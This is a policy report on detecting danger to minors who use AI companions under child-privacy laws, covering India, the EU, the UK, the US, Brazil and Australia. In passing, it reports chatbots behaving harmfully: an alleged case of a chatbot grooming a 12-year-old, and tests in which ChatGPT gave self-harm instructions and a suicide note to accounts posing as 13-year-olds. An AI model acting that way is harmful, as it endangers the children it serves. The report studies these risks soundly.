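# Protecting minors who use AI companions when the law restricts monitoring of children

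## What are AI companions, and why do child safety and child privacy pull apart?

An AI companion is a chatbot that can sustain a personal, relationship-like conversation over many sessions, even if its maker doesn't sell it for that purpose. Chatbots are about 60 years old, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), but the early ones adapted poorly to individual users. Current ones run on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to produce plausible replies. They can talk about almost anything, from a bad day at school to a wish to be dead. Many of their users are minors, meaning people under 18 unless a particular law sets another age.

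Under child safety laws, providers are increasingly expected to notice when a young user is in danger. But data protection laws restrict, and in some places forbid, behavioural monitoring and profiling of children. Behavioural monitoring means observing what a person does over time to learn or predict something about them. Profiling, in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. A provider that checks a child's conversations for signs of suicide risk may well be doing both.

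### Which chatbots count

One way to define AI companions is by their design. *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes them as chatbots "designed for personalised, emotionally engaging interactions" and names Character.AI and Replika. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique, a French law clinic, and BEUC, the European consumer organisation, list the features that distinguish these products: memory, affective mirroring (replying in the user's own emotional tone), a human-like manner and constant availability.

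But general-purpose assistants share many of those features, and people use them in the same way. In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, Goutbeek (2026) therefore counts ChatGPT as a companion whenever someone uses it for emotional interaction. He adds that many people who come to treat a chatbot as a therapist, friend or partner weren't looking for one, but started with a practical task and came to trust the chatbot. A 13-year-old who opened an account for maths homework can come to treat it the same way without installing a "companion" app.

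Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, which advises the state's legislature, reached a similar view in *AI Chatbots* (2026). It cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that only 5% of people who use AI for emotional support had used a chatbot marketed for companionship. The pattern looks similar among young people. The Jed Foundation's *AI Can Be a Bridge to Care* describes a survey of over 1,300 Americans aged 13 to 24, in which 12% had used generative AI for their mental health. Of those, 69% had used tools not designed for that purpose.

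Dedicated companapps may still be riskier than general-purpose chatbots. JCOTS also reports a 2025 test in which researchers simulated adolescent health crises on 25 chatbots. The general-purpose ones responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, the dedicated companions only 22.2% of the time. Legislators therefore have some reason to single out the dedicated apps, and one of two bills before Virginia's legislature in 2026 did so, covering only chatbots that simulate a sustained human-like relationship. The other covered nearly any large service that can hold an open-ended conversation over several turns. This broader definition includes the emotional use of chatbots, most of which the narrower one misses, but it also extends any duty to watch for danger to a great many conversations about homework.

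### How many minors use them, and for what

Most American teenagers use chatbots, and a minority use them for company or comfort. Estimates depend a good deal on the question asked. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Common Sense Media, 2025) found that 72% of 13- to 17-year-olds had ever used an AI companion. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey, asked the same age group a few months later what they had used chatbots for, and only 12% mentioned emotional support or advice.

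These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the 72% is best read as an upper limit. Common Sense Media defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", as Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reported, and told respondents that ChatGPT or Claude could count. Jacqueline Nesi, who studies teenagers and technology, thinks the results may be slightly inflated if some respondents took the question to mean any chatbot, according to Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions*.

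The results of a newer survey, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), fall in between. Of the children who use AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it (roughly 32% of all the children in the sample). Most of them did so rarely, and only 5% of AI users did so daily. When asked whom they would turn to first with such problems, 56% of all the children named a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. Among children who rated their own happiness at six out of ten or lower, 16% named a chatbot. Heavy reliance seems to be concentrated among children who are already struggling.

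British surveys show the same habit. The Youth Endowment Fund's *AI and Teenagers* reports that a quarter of teenagers in England and Wales have turned to chatbots for mental health support. Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions* (2026) reports that about half of teenagers who already use companions had confided something serious at least once. It covers only those users, so its figures don't represent teenagers in general.

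The Jed Foundation, an American suicide-prevention charity, found the highest numbers, and NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) gives the main results. The charity drew its sample from 21 schools and school districts enrolled with it, so the results may not apply nationwide. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) covers the youngest users.

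| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, April–May 2025 | 1,060 US teens, 13–17 | 72% had ever used an AI companion; 52% did so at least a few times a month |
| McClain and colleagues, September–October 2025 | 1,458 US teens, 13–17 | 64% used chatbots; 54% for schoolwork, 16% for casual conversation, 12% for emotional support or advice |
| Jed Foundation, October 2025–April 2026, from NPR | About 5,500 US students, 9–17 | 90% had used a chatbot; nearly two-thirds used one both for schoolwork and for company or in distress |
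| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | 1,204 US children, 9–17 | 67% had used chatbots; 37% of AI users had discussed feelings or personal problems |
| Youth AI Safety Institute, published October 2026 | 1,211 US children, 9–17 | 65% had used AI in their free time, including 36% of 9-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds |
| Youth Endowment Fund | Nearly 11,000 teens in England and Wales, 13–17 | 25% had used chatbots for mental health support |
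| Bangor University, published January 2026 | 1,009 UK teenage companion users, 13–18 | 52% had confided something important or serious |

Figures on mental health advice from AI chatbots often mix minors with young adults. Psychiatric News' *More Than One in Eight U.S. Youth Use AI Chatbots* covers an early 2025 survey of 1,058 people aged 12 to 21. According to JCOTS, 22.2% of those aged 18 and over used chatbots for this advice, so the rate among minors must have been below one in eight. The "nearly 1 in 5" figure in Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026) also combines the two groups.

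### What a provider may need to notice

Self-harm risk comes first because a missed case can end in death, and several families have sued providers after losing a child. In the Jed Foundation's data, students who used AI when in emotional distress reported more past suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, the foundation's research head, told NPR that the data cannot show whether the chatbots worsen distress or distressed students seek them out. The answer matters little for noticing danger, because either way the students who confide in a chatbot are at higher risk than their classmates.

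Grooming is winning a child's trust in order to exploit the child sexually. The groomer may be an adult who reaches the child through a platform's other features, but a chatbot's own messages can follow the same pattern. Quartz's *Kids are turning to AI for friendship* mentions a British member of parliament's account of a chatbot allegedly grooming a 12-year-old. Grooming is hard to spot because each step may look friendly on its own.

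A false age undermines the other protections, because a provider cannot apply rules for children to a user it believes is an adult. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, but the Youth AI Safety Institute found that nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion.

Children often don't tell their parents when something goes wrong, which makes it harder to rely on parents to notice. In a 2026 Common Sense Media survey, 17% of chatbot users had seen a chatbot say or show something they felt wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age, and only a third of those had told a trusted adult.

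### What else may be done with a message

A companion has to process a message to answer it, unlike a postal service, which can deliver a letter unopened. Unless the model runs on the child's own device, every word goes to the provider's computers. A rule against any processing of what children type would therefore amount to a ban on the service. The dispute is about what else the provider may do with the text. The provider could run a second model over the text to look for danger, keep it for a year, combine it with last month's messages, pass it to an employee or alert a parent. It could also train its next model on the text or use it to sell advertising.

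That last use is plausible. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would bring advertising to ChatGPT's free tier, and Goutbeek argues that intimate data makes targeted advertising more valuable, which gives companies a reason to encourage users to disclose more. An archive of children's confidences kept for safety would be just as useful for advertising. Any rule that permits such an archive has to control what else the company does with it.

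Monitoring can also harm the child. Users surveyed by Bangor University valued being able to say things without fear of criticism, including things they might not share with their peers. A teenager who expects a moderator or parent to see every message may stop writing about such things, and the provider then cannot detect them. None of these surveys measured how often that would happen. The adult who receives an alert also does not always help. In the survey of 13- to 24-year-olds that The Jed Foundation describes, those whose caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help, or who did not know that professional help was possible, were two to three times as likely to have used AI for their mental health.

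### One message, one conversation, one history

The more of a child's messages a provider reviews together, the more it must keep. Leila, an invented 14-year-old, talks to an AI companion most evenings. On Thursday she writes that she has given her headphones to her cousin because she won't need them.

A message check covers only that one message and probably wouldn't flag it, since people give headphones away for many reasons. The provider needs to hold the text only while the check runs, and can discard the result at once if nothing looks wrong.

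A conversation check assesses all of Thursday's conversation. Twenty minutes earlier, Leila had written that she couldn't see the point of next year, and the two remarks together are worrying in a way that neither is alone. This check needs the text of the current conversation, which the chatbot needs anyway to keep track of what has been said. The provider can delete the text when the conversation ends.

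A history check uses a record kept across conversations. Three weeks ago Leila mentioned cutting herself, and since then she has stopped talking about her friends. To connect these facts with Thursday's conversation, the provider must keep a lasting record linked to her account, whether full transcripts, short summaries or a running risk score. A score takes up far less space than a transcript, but it is still a lasting judgement about one child's mental health. If the companion has a memory feature, the provider may already hold such a record so that the chatbot can ask how the chemistry test went, but estimating Leila's risk of suicide is a different purpose.

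Some dangers are hard to detect in a single message. Virginia's broader bill, for example, would have required operators to identify users who were developing emotional dependence, which one message can't reveal. A chatbot's behavior can also change over time. Goutbeek describes tests in which researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate opened ChatGPT accounts posing as 13-year-olds. They obtained self-harm instructions within two minutes, but a detailed suicide plan and note only after 65 minutes. The models have changed since those 2025 tests, but the results are still a reason to check long conversations as a whole.

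### How often an alarm is right

At any of these scales the work usually falls to a classifier, a model that assigns a text or image to a category such as "self-harm risk" or "no risk". Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it catches. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone. A classifier can score well on both and still raise mostly false alarms, because the outcome also depends on the base rate, meaning how common the thing sought is among everyone whom the provider checks. The figure that matters to a child who triggers an alarm is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are correct:

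PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The top line is the share of all checks that end in a correct alarm. The bottom line adds the false alarms, which are non-cases that the classifier wrongly flags. When the danger is rare, nearly everyone is a non-case, so even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. For more than half of the alarms to be correct, sensitivity × base rate must exceed (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate). With a rare danger, the false alarm rate (1 − specificity) must therefore be lower than roughly the base rate, even if sensitivity is perfect.

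The base rate also changes with the unit. The share of teenagers who think about suicide in a given year is far higher than the share of their messages that mention it, so a sensitivity and specificity that would serve well for children may serve badly for single messages. Repetition adds to the problem. If a classifier checks *n* harmless messages and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − specificity^*n*, which climbs towards certainty for a child who chats every night. (Real errors are not independent: a teenager with a dark sense of humour will set off the same alarm again and again.)

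A provider can cut false alarms by making the classifier harder to trigger, but then it misses more children in danger. To reduce both kinds of error, it needs a better model or more context, and the context that would help most with Leila is her history. Safety and privacy conflict here because her history is also the record that data protection law gives the provider most reason not to keep.

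## Which kinds of monitoring does data protection law forbid?

If Leila lived in India, the company behind her AI companion would soon have no clear right to study her history, even to find out whether she was suicidal. In the European Union, it might have that right, but only if it found a legal ground for handling data about her mental health. Laws elsewhere mostly stop companies from using a child's profile to sell things, and restrict safety checks less.

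### India bans the activity itself

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 (DPDP Act) goes furthest. Section 9(3), which DPDP Wiki's *Section 9* reproduces from the official gazette, forbids "tracking or behavioural monitoring of children" and advertising targeted at them. The Act defines a child as anyone under 18. The ban applies to every "data fiduciary", meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data, which plainly includes companion providers.

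Parents can't waive the ban. Section 9(1) requires a parent's verifiable consent before a company processes any of a child's data, but section 9(3) has no exception for consent. A father who wanted the companion to monitor his daughter for signs of suicide risk couldn't authorise it.

The ban takes effect in May 2027. DPDP Wiki gives the date as 13 May, while a law firm's client alert, Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Enforcement of DPDP Act and Notification of DPDP Rules* (2025), gives 14 May. Both dates reflect an eighteen-month period, and they seem to differ because one is counted from the date on the notification and the other from its publication. Taxmann's *India's DPDP Act and Rules 2025* also puts the children's provisions in this last phase. After that, a company that breaches its duties towards children can face a penalty of up to 200 crore rupees (2 billion rupees, or roughly $20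 million).

Neither the Act nor its Rules define tracking or behavioural monitoring. Merely reading a message to answer it can't be forbidden monitoring, because the Act lets companies process children's data with a parent's consent. In ordinary usage, monitoring also suggests watching over time. The drafting history slightly supports a narrow reading. A 2019 bill would have barred certain companies from "profiling" children as well as tracking and monitoring them, and it defined profiling as analysing or predicting a person's behaviour, attributes or interests. The 2023 Act doesn't use the word "profiling". A provider could argue that a single automated judgement about one message is profiling at most, and that Parliament chose not to ban profiling. A regulator could answer that a companion which runs the same check on every message, every night, is monitoring the child, whatever each check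 is called. The Data Protection Board, which will decide such cases, can't yet apply section 9 because the section isn't in force.

The government has since issued an order, which clarifies the consent requirements for children according to India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026). An order of this type can only remove practical difficulties and can't contradict the Act, so it couldn't have lifted the ban.

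### Do India's exemptions cover suicide detection?

Section 9(4) lets the government exempt some kinds of organisation and some purposes, and it did so in the Fourth Schedule to the 2025 Rules. DPDP Wiki's *Fourth Schedule* reproduces the schedule in full.

Part A exempts organisations by type. Hospitals, mental health establishments and healthcare professionals may process a child's data to provide health services, but only as far as the child's health requires. Allied health professionals may do so to support a treatment or referral plan. Schools may track and monitor children for educational activities or for the safety of enrolled pupils. Crèches may monitor the children in their care for safety, and firms that drive children to school may track the children's location on the way.

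A companion that anyone can download belongs to none of these groups, even if its users treat it as a therapist. The same software might qualify if a school ran it for its pupils, because the school would then decide why and how to process the data. The law could therefore allow Leila's companion to watch for signs of crisis on her school account but forbid it to do so on her own phone. Nobody has tested this reading of the Schedule, but it follows from the fact that the Schedule exempts institutions instead of activities.

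Part B exempts certain purposes, and any company can rely on it. Two of its six items, government benefits and accounts used only for email, are irrelevant to AI companions. The other four may be relevant.

Item 5 covers processing to ensure that information, services or advertisements likely to harm a child's well-being are "not accessible to the child", as far as that purpose requires. It fits an output check well. It probably also lets a provider classify the child's own message, since the chatbot must recognise a request for self-harm instructions in order to refuse it. A provider could stretch item 5 further. Because what counts as harmful depends on the reader, it might argue that it has to notice Leila's state of mind to tell which replies would hurt her. But even this reading only justifies changing the chatbot's replies. It doesn't justify alerting her mother or storing a risk score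 until next month, because neither blocks any content.

Item 1 covers powers, functions and duties "in the interests of a child" under any Indian law. It would cover monitoring for suicide risk if a statute required companion providers to respond to that risk. The nearest existing duty is in the Protection of Children from Sexual Offences Act 2012, which requires anyone who knows of a sexual offence against a child, or fears that one is likely, to report it. That duty supports reporting what a provider has already found, but it doesn't obviously require or permit a search, and it doesn't cover suicidal thoughts.

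Item 4 allows a company to find a child's real-time location for her safety. An AI companion provider could use it to direct an ambulance to her, but not to detect that she needs one. Item 6 covers confirming that a user is not a child and checking a parent's identity before accepting consent. Whether it also covers predicting age from conversations is a separate question.

The Act also has two provisions outside the Schedule that a provider might try to rely on. Section 7 allows processing without consent to respond to a medical emergency that threatens someone's life. This could help when a child writes that she is in immediate danger, but it removes only the need for consent, and the ban in section 9(3) applies with or without consent. Section 17 is a stronger option because it lifts most of the duties in the Act's second chapter, including section 9, when the purpose of the processing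 is to prevent, detect or investigate an offence. Nothing in its wording limits it to the police. Sexual grooming of a child is an offence in India but feeling suicidal is not, so if companies can use section 17 in this way, a provider has a stronger legal case for detecting a groomer than for detecting that a 14-year-old wants to die.

So no item clearly covers a companion that detects suicidal intent and alerts someone. A provider's best remaining hope is section 9(5), which lets the government lower the age limit for a particular company whose processing is "verifiably safe". If the government set a company's limit at 16, the company could monitor 16- and 17-year-olds, but not Leila, who is younger.

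A company that the Fourth Schedule exempts from sections 9(1) and 9(3) would still have to comply with section 9(2), which forbids processing likely to harm a child's well-being. Alerting a parent who responds with violence could breach section 9(2).

### When a safety check is profiling in the EU

The GDPR has no general ban on monitoring children. It sets conditions on what the company does with their data, and these become stricter as the data become more revealing. Its definition of profiling, in Article 4(4), includes automated evaluation of a person's health or behaviour and sets no minimum period. A classifier that reads one message from Leila and returns "suicide risk: high" is therefore profiling her. Brief checks like this may fall outside the Indian ban, but under the GDPR they create duties for the company, though they are not prohibited outright.

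The result is also health data. Article 4(15) defines health data to include any personal data about mental health that reveal a person's state of health, and the EU's Court of Justice has read such categories broadly. In a 2022 Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, it held that data count as sensitive if someone can deduce sensitive facts from them, such as a person's sexual orientation from a spouse's name. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it treated orders for non-prescription medicines as health data even though the buyer might have wanted them for someone else. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it held that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, so a false alarm is health data too.

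Under Recital 38 of the GDPR, children's data should get specific protection when companies use it for marketing or to create user profiles. Recitals are explanatory passages that precede the articles. They aren't binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

Article 22 also gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Alerting Leila's parents, calling the police or closing her account would very likely have such effects, while showing her a helpline number probably wouldn't. If the decision is based on health data, Article 22(4) allows it only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and requires safeguards in both cases. Recital 71 adds that such a measure "should not concern a child".

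European regulators do not treat Recital 71 as an absolute ban, although taken alone it would seem to rule out automatic alerts about minors. Their joint guidelines on automated decisions, which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) later endorsed, give protecting a child's welfare as an example of when an exception might be necessary. Providers can also have a person review the classifier's output before any alert is sent, but this takes the decision out of Article 22 only if the reviewer exercises real judgement. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, about credit scoring, the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if someone else then relies heavily on it. To exercise real judgement, the reviewer must read what the child wrote, which means that a stranger sees the child's private messages.

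### Finding a legal ground for the check

To detect suicide risk among users in the EU, a provider needs a legal ground under Article 6 of the GDPR, as for any personal data, and an exception to Article 9's ban on processing health data. Article 6 is easier to satisfy because a provider can often claim a legitimate interest in keeping its users alive, which is not an exception under Article 9. The provider must still weigh that interest against the user's own interests, especially if the user is a child.

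Both articles allow processing to protect someone's life, or "vital interests", but the Article 9 version applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. That may cover a young child, but it fits a 16-year-old poorly if national law lets her consent to online services by herself. This ground also fits an emergency better than routine monitoring. Once Leila has written that she is about to hurt herself, telling an ambulance crew is necessary to protect her life. It is much harder to argue that scanning every other user's conversations is necessary, although her message might have gone unnoticed without the scan.

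Explicit consent can cover routine checks. Under Article 8, children can consent to an online service's use of their data from the age of 16, or from a lower age set by their country, with a minimum of 13. A parent must agree for younger children. But consent must be freely given and easy to withdraw, so the teenagers most worried about discovery can refuse it. Involving a parent can also deter a child whose problem is at home from seeking help. Under Recital 38, parental consent should not be necessary for preventive or counselling services offered directly to a child. A charity's crisis chatbot could rely on that recital, but the provider of a companion sold as entertainment would struggle to, and may not want to describe its product as counselling.

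The public interest exception avoids these difficulties, but a company can't invoke it on its own authority. Article 9(2)(g) requires a law of the EU or a member state that is proportionate and protects the people concerned. No EU-wide statute gives companion providers that basis for detecting suicide risk. Judging by the nearest precedent, a law that merely allows detection would not be enough. A temporary EU regulation allowed messaging services to search voluntarily for child sexual abuse. When the Commission proposed to extend it, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which advises the EU's institutions, accepted that the aim was legitimate but objected that the regulation lacked a clear legal basis for processing personal data and needed effective safeguards against "general and indiscriminate scanning" (EDPS, 2026).

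For now, the most defensible approach is probably to rely on explicit consent for the routine check and on vital interests for the emergency that follows. Neither basis covers a teenager who refuses consent and hasn't yet said anything alarming.

The EDPB could reduce the uncertainty with its guidelines on children's data, but it hadn't finished them when it last reported on them. EDPB's *Data Protection Day 2026* (2026) described them as work in progress in January 2026, as did a later EDPB notice that Europrivacy reposted after March. The GDPR itself may also change. In February, EDPB and EDPS's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) supported the aim of simplification behind a package of proposed amendments but raised "key concerns".

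### What the Digital Services Act forbids

Article 28(2) of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) forbids online platforms to show advertisements based on profiling when they are aware "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. It doesn't forbid profiling for safety. Article 28(3) adds that platforms need not process extra personal data to find out whether a user is a minor. This limits what Article 28 can oblige a platform to do but doesn't prohibit age checks, although people sometimes read it that way. A platform that wants to collect more data still has to justify it under the GDPR. The DSA applies without prejudice to the GDPR, as EDPB (2025) pointed out in comments on the Commission's draft guidelines, so profiling that Article 28 doesn't forbid may still be unlawful.

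Many companions fall outside Article 28 because it covers online platforms, which the DSA defines as services that store information from their users and disseminate it to the public. A private conversation with a chatbot isn't disseminated to anyone. The article does apply when a company builds a companion into a social network. The Commission's guidelines, published on EUR-Lex, mention the growing integration of chatbots and companions into online platforms among the risks to minors. The article may also apply to at least the public part of a companion app where users publish characters for others to talk to. The Special Panel on Child Safety Online (2026), a group advising the Commission, listed AI companions separately from online platforms in its definitions, which suggests that it didn't regard companions as simply a type of platform.

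The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, dated 17 September 2026, is meant to close the gap. Its Article 14 would apply directly to AI companions and general chatbots accessible to minors. These systems could not by default reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, or analysis derived from it, unless safety required it (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). Recital 32 justifies the restriction on the grounds that memory allows a chatbot to accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. Roeingh points out that a companion with no memory would also forget that a child had disclosed suicidal thoughts the evening before.

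The proposal would thus take the opposite position to India's. It would ban memory by default but allow it for safety, while Indian law has exceptions for doctors, schools and harmful content but no clear one for this. But an exception to a ban on memory isn't automatically an Article 9 exception for health data, and it would help if the EU's legislators said which law provides one. They have time to do so, because the Parliament and the Council still had to settle their positions in late November, according to Meineck (2026) in *EU-Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor Alterskontrollen*.

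### Britain, the United States, Brazil and Australia

The United Kingdom has gone furthest towards giving safety work its own legal ground. The Children's Code, which the Information Commissioner's Office issued in 2020, applies to online services that under-18s are likely to use. These services must keep profiling off by default unless they have a compelling reason not to, taking the child's best interests into account. They must also protect the child from harmful effects of any profiling they do. Under the code, safeguarding and preventing sexual exploitation can justify profiling that a child can't switch off.

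The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a list of "recognised legitimate interests" to British data protection law. One of them is safeguarding vulnerable people, including everyone under 18, from physical, mental or emotional harm. A company that relies on this ground must still show that the processing is necessary, but it no longer has to balance its interest against the child's privacy. The new ground satisfies only Article 6, and processing health data requires a further condition. The company can use a safeguarding condition in the Data Protection Act 2018, which applies to children when a substantial public interest makes the processing necessary and there is an accepted reason for not getting consent, such as that asking for it would defeat the protection. Together the two provisions provide a legal basis for safeguarding that the EU lacks. They were written with schools, charities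 and social workers in mind, though, and a company whose companion scans every user would still have to show that a less intrusive check wouldn't work.

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) protects only children under 13, so it does not cover Leila, who is 14. It applies only to services that are directed at children or whose operators actually know a child's age. COPPA relies on parental consent, and has no ban on behavioural monitoring comparable to India's once parents have consented. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tightened its COPPA rule in 2025, with most duties applying from April 2026. Operators may no longer keep children's data indefinitely, and they need separate parental consent to disclose the data to third parties unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC has said that disclosing data to train AI is not integral. To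 protect a child's safety, an older exception lets an operator collect the child's and a parent's names and contact details without prior consent, as long as it uses them for nothing else. This exception would cover emailing a parent, but not keeping a record of the child's moods.

Brazil's 2025 statute on children online, usually called the ECA Digital, bans profiling minors or analysing their emotions to target commercial advertising at them. The ban on emotional analysis is relevant to AI companions because they work by responding to emotion. The statute doesn't generally ban monitoring for safety, but it bars the government from using regulations made under it to impose mass, generic or indiscriminate surveillance. A future Brazilian rule requiring providers to scan every child's conversations could be invalid for that reason.

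Australia is writing a Children's Online Privacy Code, which a 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act requires the Information Commissioner to register by 10 December 2026. The code is meant to cover a wide range of online services that children are likely to use, so it could apply to AI companions that aren't part of a social network. Until it takes effect, Australia's general privacy principles apply to companions that children use. These principles treat health information as sensitive but don't specifically limit the profiling of minors.

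### The three scales of checking under Indian and EU law

The table applies the Indian and EU rules to a companion that looks for suicide risk without a specific legal duty to do so. The Indian entries describe the position from May 2027.

| Check | Law | Settled | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message check, result discarded | India | A parent must consent unless an exemption applies | Probably not behavioural monitoring; item 5 may cover it if it only changes the reply |
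| Message check, result discarded | EU | Needs an Article 6 ground, and an Article 9 exception for health data | A risk label is profiling even for one message; explicit consent is the likeliest exception |
| Conversation check, deleted afterwards | India | As for a message check | Unclear, because one evening may or may not be long enough to count as monitoring |
| Conversation check, deleted afterwards | EU | As for a message check | Easier to defend than a history check, since the chatbot already needs the text |
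| History check | India | No listed purpose names self-harm detection | Almost certainly behavioural monitoring, so forbidden |
| History check | EU | Also needs a defined purpose and a time limit for storage | Hard to justify for every user without a specific law |

Whether Indian law forbids monitoring depends mostly on how long the company watches, while in the EU the answer depends more on what the company learns. A provider could run Thursday's message check on Leila with little risk under India's section 9(3) and still need an Article 9 exception to run it in France.

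The distinction also affects the companion's ordinary memory. A chatbot that remembers Leila's quarrels and moods to bring up later is observing her over time, and section 9(3) doesn't distinguish between doing so to keep her safe and doing so to make the chatbot more appealing. Indian regulators might decide that remembering what a user has said is simply part of the service. If they don't, a provider that searches this history for signs of danger can't defend itself by saying it already had the history.

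### The dispute over exemptions

Krishaank Jugiani, a technology policy researcher at the Indian organisation CUTS International, thinks the ban will make children less safe. In *Empowering Young Minds* (Jugiani, 2025), he argues that behavioural monitoring can reveal cyberbullying and predatory behaviour in time for someone to intervene, and that the same rule shouldn't apply to a 7-year-old and a 17-year-old. He would permit monitoring for safety and prohibit profiling for advertising. He was writing about the draft Rules and found their exemptions too narrow. The final Rules added an exemption for a child's real-time location but none for detecting distress, so his objection still applies.

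This argument is strongest where companions differ from other apps. A video service can show a child age-appropriate videos without knowing anything about her mood. Leila, by contrast, has told her companion about her self-harm, perhaps without telling anyone else, and a law that stops the provider from connecting her remarks makes the provider ignore a warning it has already received. However, Jugiani does not estimate how many children monitoring would protect.

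Opponents of a wide exemption can reply that "safety" barely limits what a company may collect. Sleep, friendships, sexuality, family income and school marks can all help predict whether a teenager is at risk, so a provider could justify recording all of them. Jugiani's own article groups safety with commercial purposes, listing tailored content and advertising that pays for free services among the other benefits of behavioural monitoring. Companies have also misused data they collected to protect users. Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then used them to target advertisements. In 2022 it paid a $150 million penalty for the practice, which the FTC said had affected more than 140 million people over about six years.

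A ban on reuse meets part of this objection. The EU already bans video-sharing platforms from using minors' data for direct marketing, profiling or behaviourally targeted advertising, as European Commission (2026) notes in a reply to the European Parliament. The underlying directive applies that rule to data gathered through age checks and parental controls, which makes it a close model for data gathered through suicide checks. But a regulator may take years to discover a breach, as the Twitter case shows. An exemption's conditions on storage therefore matter more than its purpose. If an exemption allows history checks, the public has to trust the company for as long as it holds the history, whereas checks that leave no record give the company little to misuse.

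The European Data Protection Supervisor took a similar approach to necessity in its November 2026 opinion on the KIDS Act. According to Meineck, it asked legislators to examine whether milder measures, such as safer design without age checks, might work as well. Under the same test, a provider would have to show what it learns from a month of Leila's conversations that it doesn't learn from Thursday evening's alone.

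India could resolve the dispute under its own law without amending the Act, because section 9(4) leaves the list of exempt purposes to the Rules. The government could add a seventh item to Part B for detecting a serious and immediate threat to a child's life. It could limit this exemption to the current conversation and require the provider to delete the result unless a person has to act on it.

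## What do child safety laws require companion providers to notice?

California and New York have passed the most comprehensive American laws on minors and chatbots. Both require providers to recognise when a user expresses suicidal thoughts and to point that user to help, but neither requires them to study a child's history. Most of the other duties concern what the chatbot says and how it works, and a provider can meet those without learning anything about a particular child except, in some cases, her age. The EU's proposed law may be harder to meet without knowing more about the child, because it targets a harm that can take months to develop.

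### California's first law

SB 243 has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). Because this definition depends on what a chatbot can do, rather than what it was designed for, Eichen and Leong expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots (*Adam's Law*, 2026, an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen). The definition excludes customer service bots and simple voice assistants, as well as video game characters that can't discuss subjects such as self-harm.

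Operators must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring a user to a crisis service if the user "expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm". This duty covers users of every age, and operators can meet it with a message check. It would apply if Leila wrote that she wanted to be dead, but it probably wouldn't apply to her remark about giving away her headphones, because that remark doesn't express a wish to die.

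If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. The reports can't include personal information, so an operator only needs to count referrals, without recording which children received them. Operators must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the law sets no minimum accuracy.

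### Adam's Law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. An earlier version would have required operators to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors, according to the bill history at CalMatters (2026). That open-ended duty could have given a cautious company a reason to watch children closely. The legislature dropped the duty and kept a list of specific ones, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces.

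An operator must either determine every user's age or give every user the protections meant for children. To determine age, it first relies on an age signal, an age bracket that an operating system or app store passes to an app. If no signal is available, the operator must use a method that satisfies the state's social media law.

Protecting everyone avoids age checks but makes the product much less attractive to adults. The chatbot couldn't express romantic interest in them, and by default it would forget earlier conversations and stop after two hours a day. The operator could relax those defaults only for someone it actually knew to be an adult. A company that sells companionship will probably prefer to check ages, while the maker of a homework helper might not mind the limits. Operators can also exclude children, and then they only have to determine ages and publish how they do it.

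Operators that admit children need a fuller crisis protocol. If an operator "determines there is a credible and imminent threat" that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of two things:

- notify the parent, if the child's account is linked to a parent's and the alert wouldn't risk serious harm to the child, and tell the child that it is doing so; or
- give the child a direct connection to 988, the American crisis line, or an equivalent service.

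The operator can choose the crisis line even if a parent's account is linked, so the law doesn't guarantee that a parent will find out.

The duty begins only when the operator determines that there is a threat, and the law doesn't specify how to determine this. A company might argue that it determined nothing because it never looked. But SB 243's referral duty remains in force, and it can't work unless the company recognises what users express. A child who suffers actual harm from a breach of the crisis protocol can also sue. Still, nothing in the wording requires operators to search past conversations for warning signs.

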